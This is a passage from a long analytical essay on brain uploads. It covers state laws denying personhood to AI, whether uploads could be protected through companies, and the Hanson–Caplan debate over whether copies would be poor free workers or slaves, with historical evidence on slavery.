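A judge is therefore unlikely to call the first upload a human being. It would be easier to rule that "person" in one statute covered uploads, without deciding their status for every other purpose. American judges tend to leave even that change to legislatures. Liebman urges them not to, arguing that the legislatures of Idaho and Utah relied on misinformation when they denied personhood to AI systems, animals and nature.

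### State laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence

None of these laws or bills mentions uploads. Whether they would cover one depends on their wording, and among them only the Ohio text defines artificial intelligence.

| State | Status in mid-2026 | Words that might cover an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | "artificial intelligence"; "inanimate objects" |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | "artificial intelligence"; "an inanimate object" |
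| Tennessee | In force since April 2026 | "a software program"; "computer hardware"; "any type of machine" |
| Ohio | Bill before the House | "software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" |

Nobody seems to have considered a human mind running on a computer when Idaho passed its law. The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). Liebman writes that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about trees that owned themselves, an orangutan with legal rights and a brothel staffed by robots. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, so she changed the word to "nonhuman animals".

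The wording leaves an upload some room for argument. Most people would call a thinking computer program artificial intelligence, but an upload's intelligence would be copied from a human being, not designed by engineers. The server would plainly be an inanimate object, but a conscious mind running on it might not be. The statute, as printed in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides only that these things "shall not be granted personhood". An upload could claim that it was Nora, who had always been a person, and so was not asking to be granted personhood.

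The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) removes that last argument, because it forbids courts and other public bodies to "recognize" legal personhood as well as to grant it. The law also defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but it uses the term only to exclude other living organisms, and an upload would not be a living organism in the biological sense. An upload's lawyer would therefore still have to argue about what "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate object" mean. A Utah judge would probably rule against the upload. Walt Brooks, the bill's sponsor, told senators that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it". The article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* contrasts the law with Utah's treatment of an unborn child as a human being at any stage of development. An embryo could therefore have protection in Utah that an upload with a lifetime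 of memories lacked.

Tennessee's law is the clearest of those in force, because an upload would be a software program. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) says the sponsors were worried about AI systems running companies and standing for election. An upload could argue that the sponsors never meant to exclude people like it, but judges usually follow a law's clear wording whatever its sponsors intended. A better argument might be that definitions in the state's code apply "unless the context otherwise requires", a phrase in Justia's *Definition of terms used in code* (2014). The law's scope is also slightly uncertain. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy reports that it restricts only "person", while the law firm Orrick also lists "human being", "life" and "natural person". If only "person" changed, a statute that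 protected a "human being" might still cover an upload.

Ohio's bill would do the most damage to an upload. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare every AI system nonsentient, void any marriage it enters and stop it from owning property. Anything it earned would go to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The upload's lawyer might borrow the researchers' distinction between an emulation and a simulation and argue that an upload does not "simulate" thinking, but a judge would be unlikely to accept such a technical reading. The bill would also require owners to keep AI systems under proper control, which would give a host a legal reason to refuse to release an upload. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025.

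Missouri has considered both models. *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient, as Ohio's bill would, while *HB 2286* lists exclusions similar to Utah's. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts nine states with such laws or bills, including South Carolina and Washington. It also counts North Dakota, but Liebman notes that lawmakers there removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill apparently went no further, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) names a law on AI in schools as one of the few AI rules the state has adopted.

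No state can override the US Constitution, so if the federal courts decided that the Thirteenth Amendment protected uploads, nobody in Utah or Tennessee could lawfully keep one as a slave. Legislatures can also repeal their own laws, although The Regulatory Review criticizes these laws and bills for having no expiry date and not requiring a review as the science changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a Utah court to strike down that state's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

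### Protection without personhood

Laws on digital replicas protect the person imitated, not an upload of that person. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. According to Orrick's summary, people can sue anyone who knowingly uses these in advertising without consent, publishes their voice or likeness without authorisation, or distributes software whose main purpose is to produce such imitations.

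If Nora had lived in Tennessee, her heirs would hold these rights for at least ten years after her death. They could sue the company if it used the upload's voice in an advertisement without permission, and they would keep the damages. If the upload gave an interview without their permission, the broadcaster might be infringing their rights, because the law would treat the upload's voice as Nora's. California protects a dead person's likeness only if it has commercial value, so Nora's heirs might have no claim there.

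Another California law from 2024 voids some contract terms that let a company use a digital replica for work the person would otherwise have done. It applies if the contract does not describe the uses clearly and the person had no lawyer or union representing them. If the law covered Nora's contract, the company might lose its permission to use her voice and face. The upload would still have no right to refuse work or be paid for it.

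Other laws protect things that are not legal persons. Muzyka suggests that a legislature could treat uploads like human remains, which the law protects from desecration, or give them some rights without making them persons. Present laws against abusing a corpse would cover Nora's brain tissue but probably not a file made from it. Cruelty laws protect many animals from torture. Animals cannot sue, but prosecutors can enforce these laws without proving that an animal is a person. Cruelty laws would not cover an upload, because it would not be an animal. Extending them to uploads might be easier than persuading a court to recognise uploads as persons, but a cruelty law would not stop a host from owning an upload or making it work.

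### A company as a shelter

Before the scan, Nora could try to protect the upload by setting up a company to own the file and the servers. She could appoint friends as directors and require them to keep the upload running. As a legal person, the company could hold money, make contracts with hosts and sue anyone who stole the file. The upload could not join the board, because directors of Californian corporations must be natural persons. It would therefore depend on Nora's friends and whoever replaced them. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the file along with the servers.

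The upload might be able to run a company without sitting on its board. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a human founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw. Other lawyers dispute whether a company with no members could continue to exist. Linda Halsey, cited by Liebman, argues that Idaho's ban on AI personhood conflicts with the legal personhood of companies run by AI systems. The Ohio bill would prevent much of this by barring AI systems from serving as managers, directors or officers.

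Even a company that obeyed the upload would have only a company's rights. It could own property, but it could not be a victim of torture or murder. American companies do have some constitutional rights, including free speech. In *We the Corporations*, the law professor Adam Winkler argues that the Supreme Court has usually granted these because companies are associations of people who already have rights. That reasoning would not help an upload, which is not such an association. An upload would have a somewhat better claim to rights than an AI system with no human original, because it would come from someone who had held them. But Nora's death would have ended many of her rights and passed most of her property to her heirs.

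## The view that most copies would be free but poor

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that most uploads would be legally free, but that competition between copies would push their pay down to little more than the cost of their own hardware. He also thinks low pay would protect uploads from slavery, because nobody gains much by enslaving a worker they could hire for the cost of keeping her alive. The slavery argument depends on costs that nobody yet knows, and the whole scenario depends on uploads arriving before AI systems that could do the same work.

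### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with only her skills and memories. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend mostly on what contract lawyers earned.

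A lender could buy the copy's hardware and be repaid from the copy's wages, so nobody would have to give the copy any money. As an invented example, suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. The copy would spend $20,000 on electricity and upkeep and $25,000 on the loan, and the lawyer thinks its life would be worth living if it had at least $15,000 left. She will therefore accept new copies as long as lawyers earn at least $60,000. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls towards $60,000. If a rival upload thinks $5,000 is enough to live on, the rival will keep accepting copies until the wage reaches $50,000.

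Most uploads could turn down such offers without changing the result. Employers of biological workers must attract some people who want more pay, because each person who accepts less can fill only one job. Copies of a single upload who accepted low pay could fill every vacancy. Hanson expects a large fraction of contract lawyers to be copies of one person, with many of their former competitors out of work even though there would be more lawyers than before. He adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads to stop them conspiring to keep wages high, though two might be enough. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says a job's wage must cover whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for it.

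Copies of one person might be good at colluding, though. Hanson suggests that a family of copies might decide centrally how many members to create, to control prices. A family that dominated a trade could then keep its pay high until another family learned the trade. Hanson expects lenders to finance that training whenever the wage was high enough to repay the loans.

He also admits that few productive people today would work at subsistence level, but he expects selection to change that. Uploads who disliked being copied would remain few, while those who valued life even when it was hard would multiply. Lenders would look for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". Wages would stop falling only when uploads could not cut their living costs any further without doing worse work.

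### Pay close to the cost of a computer

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the argument into a standard model of economic growth. The workforce consists of humans and of machines that can replace them, which may be uploads or AI systems. An investor will pay for such a machine only if its wages cover the interest on its price and the fall in that price over time. Competition drives the wage down to this level:

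wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the computer

In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. At a 10% interest rate, a computer that cost $1,000 would have to earn about $450 a year. Two years later an equally good computer would cost $500, and the wage would be about $225. Meanwhile the world's output would grow by 45% a year instead of 4.3%. Humans who kept their share of the world's capital could become much richer while each worker's pay shrank.

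The equation is the same whether the investor collects the money by lending to an independent upload or by owning one. Hanson acknowledged to io9 that supply and demand cannot show whether uploads would be slaves or citizens, so he needs a separate argument that most would be free.

His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society. In passages that Econlib quotes, Hanson writes that pay would still vary with the cost of training, but talent would earn almost no premium because the most gifted upload could be as plentiful as any other. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. The book assumes that enough uploads are willing to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

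This poverty might not feel like human poverty. A 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, concludes that most uploads in the scenario are comfortable. In a comment on the review, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that they would typically earn about 10% more than subsistence. Virtual luxury would cost little compared with running a mind, so uploads would never need to be hungry or ill.

They would have much less security. A copy that worked for eight hours and then ended would use a third as much hardware per working hour as one that also rested for sixteen. Hanson told io9 that most working uploads would therefore be short-lived copies, although some might retire to a slower and cheaper life. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an upload too inflexible to earn its keep would be erased, "either by choice or otherwise". Hanson's 1994 essay suggests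 that some people would regard such an ending as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. Reason's reviewer quotes a similar remark from Hanson's book and questions it.

### The gain from enslaving a copy

In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson borrows an explanation of Russian serfdom from the economist Paul Krugman. Enslaving a man is pointless unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. For an upload, the sum would be:

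yearly gain = market wage − running cost − cost of guarding and concealing the copy

Hanson's example has a market wage of $100 a year and a cost of $10. The other figures in the table are invented to show how the result changes with different inputs.

| Case | Market wage | Running cost | Guarding and concealing | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's high wage | $100 | $10 | $5 | $85 |
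| Wage 10% above running cost | $11 | $10 | $5 | −$4 |
| Legal minimum wage of $50 | $50 | $10 | $5 | $35 |
| Wage that includes $9 of training debt | $20 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Slave that runs only during working hours | $11 | $3.33 | $5 | $2.67 |

At a wage of $100, someone with a stolen copy could make $85 a year from each slave. At $11, the slaveholder would lose $4 and would do better to hire a free upload. If the law kept wages at $50, slavery would be profitable again. Hanson therefore warns that a minimum wage, or a limit on copying that kept wages up, could increase hidden slavery. He thinks letting wages fall would be a more robust protection than searching every object that might contain a computer. He also told io9 that some businesspeople would evade a minimum wage by secretly copying themselves. Those copies might be willing workers, so not every hidden copy would be a slave.

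The argument about the minimum wage is sound but incomplete, because a minimum wage would also raise the pay of lawful workers who kept their jobs. Inspections and penalties could make concealment riskier, though it is uncertain how well a government could find hidden copies. Nobody can say whether a minimum wage would do more harm than good without knowing how many more slaves it would lead to.

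Low wages would also protect trained workers from theft less well than untrained ones. Hanson expects that families of uploads might charge substantially more than running cost to recover a large investment in training. In the table's fourth case, a free upload earns $20, spends $10 on running costs and $9 on training debt, and keeps $1. A thief would not pay the training debt, and would make $5 after guarding costs. This matters less for common occupations, where many copies could share the cost of training. If training a lawyer cost $1 million, each of a million copies would owe only $1. Specialists would be well worth stealing, because if only a hundred copies shared the same bill, each would owe $10,000.

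A thief could also cut out rest. If free uploads earned $11 a day and cost $10 a day to run, for eight hours of work and sixteen of rest, an owner who reset a slave every morning and ran it only for the working day would spend a third as much. Slavery would then be profitable even though free workers had almost nothing to spare. Hanson could reply that most free workers would also be short-lived copies, so competition would drive the wage down to the lower cost. But then low wages would protect uploads from slavery only if free copies agreed to end after each shift, which is much of what makes the slave's life so bad.

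Guarding might cost far less than $5. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery*, another of Hanson's posts, points out that an owner could terrify one upload into obedience and then copy it, spreading the cost over every copy. If guarding cost 50 cents, each slave would earn the owner a profit of 50 cents a year at the $11 wage, and a million slaves would earn half a million dollars. The same reader notes that with profits this small, a slight drop in output would eliminate them. If slaves produced 5% less than free workers, the owner would lose 5 cents on each.

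Hanson thinks unwilling workers would perform worse, because most jobs in his scenario are complex and motivation matters. He also thinks a lender could earn nearly as much from an indebted worker as from a slave. He allows that slavery might still be the most efficient arrangement for some jobs, and that if it were legal, copies of a single enslaved upload could fill them all. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, expects hosts to choose docile people and enslave nearly all their copies. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment.

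### Whether subsistence work under debt is exploitation

The lawyer's copy might be glad to exist and still be exploited. But it is hard to say who would be taking unfair advantage of her, because in a competitive market her lender would earn only the usual return, and an employer who paid much more than rivals would go out of business. Hanson also likens originals who would rather have many poor copies than one rich one to parents who give up leisure and money to have children.

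In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib (2016), Hanson reminds readers that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. The reviewer complains that such attempts to reassure readers consistently backfire. The comparison is also weak evidence that poverty among copies would be fair, since landlords exploited many of those humans. Unlike a medieval peasant, a copy could also begin life in debt to a lender for its own brain.

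A bankrupt upload could lose the hardware it ran on, much as a bankrupt person today may lose a house. Hanson calls this being "evicted" from its brain and body. The threat of eviction would give a lender great power over an upload that could not move its debt to another lender. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson writes that workers are more like slaves the harder it is for them to change jobs. There he presents debt as a milder alternative to slavery, but he also notes that most of the world's slaves today are in debt bondage.

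The 1956 United Nations convention on slavery covers people who pledge their own work, or the work of someone under their control, as security for a debt. This is debt bondage if the work does not reduce the debt at a fair rate, or if its length and nature have no limits. A lender who credited the copy's wages fairly and set a final date for repayment could comply.

Some of Hanson's suggestions for making loans safe would be harder to defend. He proposes that lenders might lend to a family of copies as a whole, or refuse credit to the whole family if one member deliberately defaulted. A copy could then work for years to pay off the debts of copies it had never met. If its lender were also its host and employer, it would be legally free but have almost no way to leave.

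So low pay alone does not make the scenario exploitative. An upload that could change hosts and repay its debt within a known time would be poor but not obviously wronged. Whether it was exploited would also depend on what happened when it ran out of money. Hanson suggests that poor uploads could run more slowly instead of becoming slaves, and a lender who had to offer that choice could not threaten them with deletion.

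### Whether AI would take the work first

Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* depends on the assumption that engineers might copy a brain before they understood intelligence well enough to build it from scratch. While writing his book, he told io9 that machines would need two to four centuries to match humans in most areas, judging by the progress that experienced AI researchers reported in their own subfields.

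That estimate now looks very long. In October 2024, 71 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Robin Hanson a 3% chance of winning his bet with Matthew Barnett that uploads will come before human-level AI built without copying a brain (Barnett, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*). Uploads also remain far off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post from 2026, quotes Maximilian Schons, who suggests that on optimistic assumptions the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s, but that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The post says even that emulation would probably be unable to learn or form new memories, which would make it useless as a lawyer.

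AI systems already do some of the desk work that Hanson gave to uploads. An AI model helped draft the 2026 post and produced many of its rough cost estimates and most of its appendices. By the post's calculation, an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents at current prices. Hanson's own example may have been a poor choice, since a footnote to his 1994 essay suggests that the computers of the day might already have been powerful enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

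An upload would be a very expensive competitor. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a detailed human brain model would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips, the middle estimate, would cost $40,000 an hour. The model might run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, against about $200 for a senior professional. These figures are rough, and the post cites an estimate that the brain's useful work may need only about a thousandth as much computing, which could lower the cost of an upload to around $40 an hour. But AI systems would run on the same cheap computers.

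Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. This could benefit biological workers. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. But an upload could still be unable to support itself. If an AI system running on 8 to 16 chips could do an hour of legal work in an hour, that work would be worth $16 to $32 at the same chip price. A human lawyer could live on that, but an upload running on 20,000 chips would need more than a thousand times as much to pay for its own computing power.

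AI might leave some work to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical jobs could stay human for a long time because moving and handling objects may take enormous computing power. Uploads would gain little from this, since they would need robot bodies as well as computers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will hold up for work whose results are hard to measure. Uploads might be better suited to this work than to physical jobs, because it depends on judgement in unfamiliar situations. But according to the paper, pay would collapse if someone found a way to measure the results.

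In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists predicted that American labour force participation would stay close to its historical trend until 2030. They gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. But 2030 is well before anyone expects a human upload. Hanson's wage mechanism would work only if AI remained worse or more expensive than people for decades and uploads became cheap in the meantime, which is possible but unlikely.

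### What anyone would still want an upload for

If AI did most work more cheaply than uploads, few people would enslave uploads for ordinary labour. At a running cost of $40,000 an hour, an owner would lose money by having an upload write memos. The remaining demand would come from people who specifically wanted a human mind or a particular person.

The 2026 post considers several such uses. A government might want copies of trusted people to supervise powerful AI systems, and researchers might study an upload as a working example of human values or try to make it more intelligent. The post argues that these are all weak reasons to upload people, because biological humans can advise and take part in studies without dying in a scanner, and a slightly faulty upload would be an unreliable adviser.

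Some customers might want human company. Hanson suggests in his growth paper that being served by a real human could have status value, though customers might not accept an upload as one. Relatives might want a dead parent back. The people now paying to have their brains preserved mostly hope to go on living, and for that they would need savings or someone willing to pay for them, but not an employer who wants them.

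Slowing down would make such a life cheaper, but it would still be expensive at present prices. An upload that ran for one hour in every thousand would cost about $350,000 a year and experience less than nine hours in that time.

Other buyers might want to use an upload in ways that would harm it. A company might run one through years of experience to generate training data for a cheaper imitation, which could raise serious moral concerns, according to the post. A laboratory might want a human mind for experiments, and a criminal might want a copy of a rich man to get his passwords. Low wages would not protect these uploads, because the gain would not come from their labour. If a stolen copy knew secrets worth $1 million and gave them up after ten hours of questioning, the thief would spend $400,000 on computing and keep $600,000.

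## The view that most copies would be enslaved

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, expects a large majority of uploads to be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argued this in 2016 in a series of blog posts that began as a review of *The Age of Em*. In the clearest of them, Caplan sets out five steps:

1. Most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not protect them. Empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with each other, and people feel much less of it for anything else.
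2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is uncertainty about what they can do, especially if hosts can choose docile people to copy.
4. Hosts would not have this uncertainty. They could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record the results. Every later copy would have to do as well or suffer horrible pain.
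5. Nothing would later force hosts to relent. Kindness would cost more as the upload economy grew, and docile uploads would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan does not think this would be bad, because he thinks uploads would not be conscious. He compares their pain to the pain of paper in a shredder, and expects humans to be safe and fabulously rich. But he could be right about how hosts would behave and wrong about consciousness, in which case the result could be the largest system of slavery in history.

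Caplan thinks people would treat uploads worse than animals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence, in another Econlib post, is that characters in *The Twilight Zone* change their attitude as soon as they learn someone is a machine. A reader objects that television is very weak evidence and that other stories show people feeling guilty about hurting robots. The American state laws against AI personhood fit Caplan's prediction better, although legislators do not seem to have had uploads in mind. An upload might also attract more sympathy than other software, because it could plead for its life in a voice its family knew.

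In *My Caplan Turing Test*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that research on law suggests efficiency usually decides who wins a dispute, with sympathy a minor influence. The end of American slavery better fits Caplan's view, which gives sympathy a larger role. Slave prices were close to their peak in 1860, and most economic historians think slavery was still profitable. It ended because of a war and a constitutional amendment rather than falling profits.

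### Choosing compliant workers

In his first review for Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why hosts would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He later adds that docile slaves would be more profitable because nobody would have to spend money frightening them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described how competition could favour such people. In "Life in an Algorithmic Economy", part of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), investors copy workers willing to accept subsistence pay. With enough selection, and perhaps some editing, the investors might even get workers who would give back any surplus they earned. Bostrom doubts that it would matter much whether these workers were legally slaves, since either way they would receive only the necessities of life.

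In his scenario, a typical upload would wake up eager to work, remembering that it had graduated at the top of its class, taken a holiday, slept well and heard a rousing speech. Its employer would delete it at the end of the day. This would not trouble it much, because employers would choose to copy people who did not mind being deleted. A few trainees would run for years with coaches, and the best would become templates for millions of copies a day. Frequent resets would suit a customer service agent, who might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but not someone writing a book.

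Bostrom leaves open whether this life would be pleasant. If joyful workers were the most productive, employers would choose them and the uploads might live in something like paradise, but employers would choose anxious concentration if it produced fewer mistakes. He thinks uploads should have some way to die if their lives became permanently worse than death. An unprotected upload could not rely on this, because its host could restart it.

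Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives another reason why employers would prefer workers who accept deletion. A host could save an upload at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times, so uploads who insisted on surviving would struggle to compete. The host could also test copies' loyalty in staged situations, and then run only copies made from a state that had passed. Deleting each copy after a short time would stop its loyalties from changing.

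But the copies Shulman describes are loyal to their own group, not necessarily to a human owner. A group whose members would die for each other might be unusually good at rebelling. Even if a host selected for loyalty to itself, every copy of a worker would share the same weaknesses, so an argument that persuaded one to turn against the host might persuade them all. Caplan is therefore too confident that selection would remove the danger of revolt.

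In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's post on Bostrom's chapter, someone who appears to be Hanson calls the idea of selecting workers who would give away their wages "fanciful", because workers near subsistence would have almost nothing to give. He also denies that poverty is like slavery. His argument on this point is stronger than Bostrom's, because a free upload on subsistence pay could refuse a task or leave a cruel employer. Bostrom's most compliant workers would have the same rights but no wish to use them, which raises the separate question of whether willing servitude is acceptable.

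Hanson also doubts that docile people make the best workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he writes that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name any who are. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reports that psychologists treat docility as part of passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. *My Caplan Turing Test* adds that hosts would make docility a priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Slaves would then be at a disadvantage whether they were rebellious or extremely docile.

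The link between docility and poor work holds only on average, and a host would need only one exception to copy. Suppose a host can choose from a million volunteers, and docility is unrelated to ability. The most docile 1% would be 10,000 people. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of them would score about 158 on a scale like IQ, and the best of the whole million about 173. The host would have an excellent worker, but a rival who hired free uploads could have a better one. If docile people did tend to be worse workers, the gap would be wider.

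Some hosts might accept worse work for the sake of safety. In his first review, Caplan supposes that each generation of free uploads has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth. If about a hundred generations passed in a human year, the annual risk would be around 40%. Anyone who believed those numbers would want docile uploads even if they were less productive.

### What the first volunteers could expect

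Hanson's main reply to Caplan's point about human control is that nobody would volunteer for a fatal scan without expecting decent treatment. He expects the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery.

This is a good reason to doubt that the first hosts could openly plan to enslave their customers, but weaker evidence about what would happen later. Current bans on slavery might not cover uploads, and volunteers could be wrong about their legal position. People who pay for brain preservation take an even greater risk, because they cannot know who would host them.

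Hanson also expects hosts to move on soon to scanning "the most promising young children". A child could not meaningfully volunteer to die in a scanner, so his reply does not cover them. According to the summary of *The Age of Em*, some uploads would let anyone copy and run them, so hosts would not always need to steal a copy or deceive a volunteer. Hanson concedes that he cannot offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay the same.

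Poverty has also led people to sell themselves or their children into slavery so that they could eat. Hanson thinks poor uploads would have better options, since they could run more slowly or go into debt. That is reasonable if the upload has rights and its creditor wants repayment, but those options would not help a copy that woke up as someone's property.

### Whether fear would produce good work

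In another post, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He thinks uploads would be most like the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan rightly replies in an Econlib post that research on motivation is based on workers who are free to quit. An employer who hurt them would lose them, so the absence of torture from modern offices is poor evidence of how slaves would respond to it.

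His only evidence that terror works on complex tasks is the Soviet nuclear programme. He writes that Stalin's top scientists could not flee, feared execution and produced a bomb quickly. They had reason to be afraid, because Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, supervised the project. According to a story that the historian David Holloway repeats in *Stalin and the Bomb*, Beria gave the highest honours to the people he would have shot if the first test had failed.

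Other facts make the case less useful to Caplan. The scientists could also hope for large rewards, and many believed their country needed the bomb. One physicist, Pyotr Kapitsa, quarrelled with Beria and left the project at the end of 1945. He lost his post as director of his institute but survived. Soviet spies had supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Even with that help, the main Soviet effort took about four years, while American scientists, who were free to resign, had needed about three.

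Stalin's prison design bureaus are a better example, since their engineers could not leave. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team designed a successful bomber while they were prisoners, so captives can do difficult creative work. But prisoners in these bureaus could hope to earn their release, and the authorities freed Tupolev in 1941, so nobody can tell from his case how well he would have worked from fear alone.

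Caplan argues that owners offer such rewards because they don't know exactly what each worker can do. If an owner threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile, he would have to kill 90% of his slaves. He therefore sets a lower quota and offers rewards for exceeding it. An owner who knew each worker's abilities would have less need for rewards.

History gives this some support. In both Rome and the Atlantic slave societies, slaves were more likely to be freed if their work was hard for their masters to judge. The economist Peter Temin argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman masters freed slaves often enough to give them a reason to cooperate and behave like free workers.

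Test copies would reduce a host's ignorance but not remove it. They could show how fast a lawyer reads contracts, but not whether she had found the best argument in a new case. A host could give the case to a second copy and compare the results. Checking one case in twenty this way would add about 5% to the cost of the work, but both copies might be lazy in the same way. If test copies knew that a high score would raise the quota for later copies, they would have a reason to hold back. Because they think alike, they might all do so without communicating.

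Speed could also make supervision harder. In a comment on Caplan's five steps, Peter McCluskey imagines a human owner who checks on ordinary upload workers once a day. The workers would live through three or four years between visits, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint uploads as overseers, but would then have to trust them. Copies tested and reset as Shulman describes might be trustworthy enough, though McCluskey expects companies under tight human control to be too static to compete.

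### Slavery in past societies

*The Future of Slavery* is mostly Hanson's survey of research on the economics of slavery. He divides past arrangements into four kinds:

- **Full control:** the owner dictates the work and often threatens pain, as in rowing galleys, mining silver or picking cotton.
- **Mixed control:** slaves decide many details themselves, rarely suffer pain and may keep some of their earnings. This was more common for household slaves, for those who could easily escape or commit sabotage, and for complex jobs.
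- **Debt:** workers mostly choose their own jobs and homes but owe a fixed sum or a share of their income.
- **Ransom:** slaves or people close to them buy their freedom, often with borrowed money.

Hanson's view that unwilling uploads would do complex jobs badly rests partly on the fact that owners treated some slaves better than others. Caplan accepts this but explains it differently. He thinks owners treated household slaves better because they saw them every day and felt sympathy for them, and treated artisans and city slaves better because they couldn't easily judge their output.

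Hanson also argues that slaves were usually a minority, but some of his figures need correcting. The economic historian Bradley Hansen calls Hanson's figure for the American South "simply incorrect" (*Robin Hanson on Slavery*, 2016).

| Population | Hanson's figure | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | About 10% | Modern estimates are similar; those for Italy alone range from about 15% to over 30% |
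| American South | About 10% | About a third in 1860; up to 57% in South Carolina |
| World today | About 0.3% | About 0.35% in forced labour in 2021; about 0.6% with forced marriage |
| Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), around 1790 | None given | Almost 90% |

Hanson's figure for the South is closer to the share of slaves in the whole United States, about an eighth in 1860. His broader point still holds, because slaves were rarely a majority of any large population. Moses Finley, a historian of the ancient world, counted only five true slave societies in recorded history. But slaves could become the majority where planters controlled who came, as in Saint-Domingue, where planters bought most of the population to grow sugar and coffee.

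Bradley Hansen also points out that historians do not treat indentured servitude, in which someone sells their work for a fixed number of years, as a form of slavery. He adds that Hanson's figure of 1–2% for the share of slave children fathered by white men is one of several estimates, and that up to 10% of former slaves in one set of interviews said their father was white. Even 1–2%, he argues, could mean that many owners had fathered a child with a slave, because most slaves lived on plantations with at least 15 people. Sexual abuse matters to the comparison with uploads because owners may keep slaves for reasons other than their work.

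The last correction affects Hanson's case for debt. He suggests that Southern owners did not turn their slaves into debtors either because credit markets failed or, more plausibly, because full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen points out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. This makes a general shortage of credit an unlikely explanation and strengthens the case that owners gained from full control. It does not prove that anyone would have lent to the slaves themselves, however, and state laws often made it hard to free them.

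How much they gained is disputed. Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* cites estimates that slaves in the South were up to 70% more productive than free workers. Critics replied that the figures came from a year with an exceptional cotton harvest, which favored slave farms because they grew more cotton. The role of violence is also disputed. The amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the increase to torture, while the economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute it mainly to better varieties of cotton.

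The economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimate that after emancipation, the hours worked per person in the rural black population fell by between a quarter and just over a third. Slavery had forced people to work much more than they chose to once free. A host would get less extra work by enslaving an upload who already wanted to work nearly all the time. Cotton picking is also easy to measure, since an overseer can weigh each basket, so these figures are weak evidence about enslaving lawyers or engineers.

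### Scarce workers and serfdom

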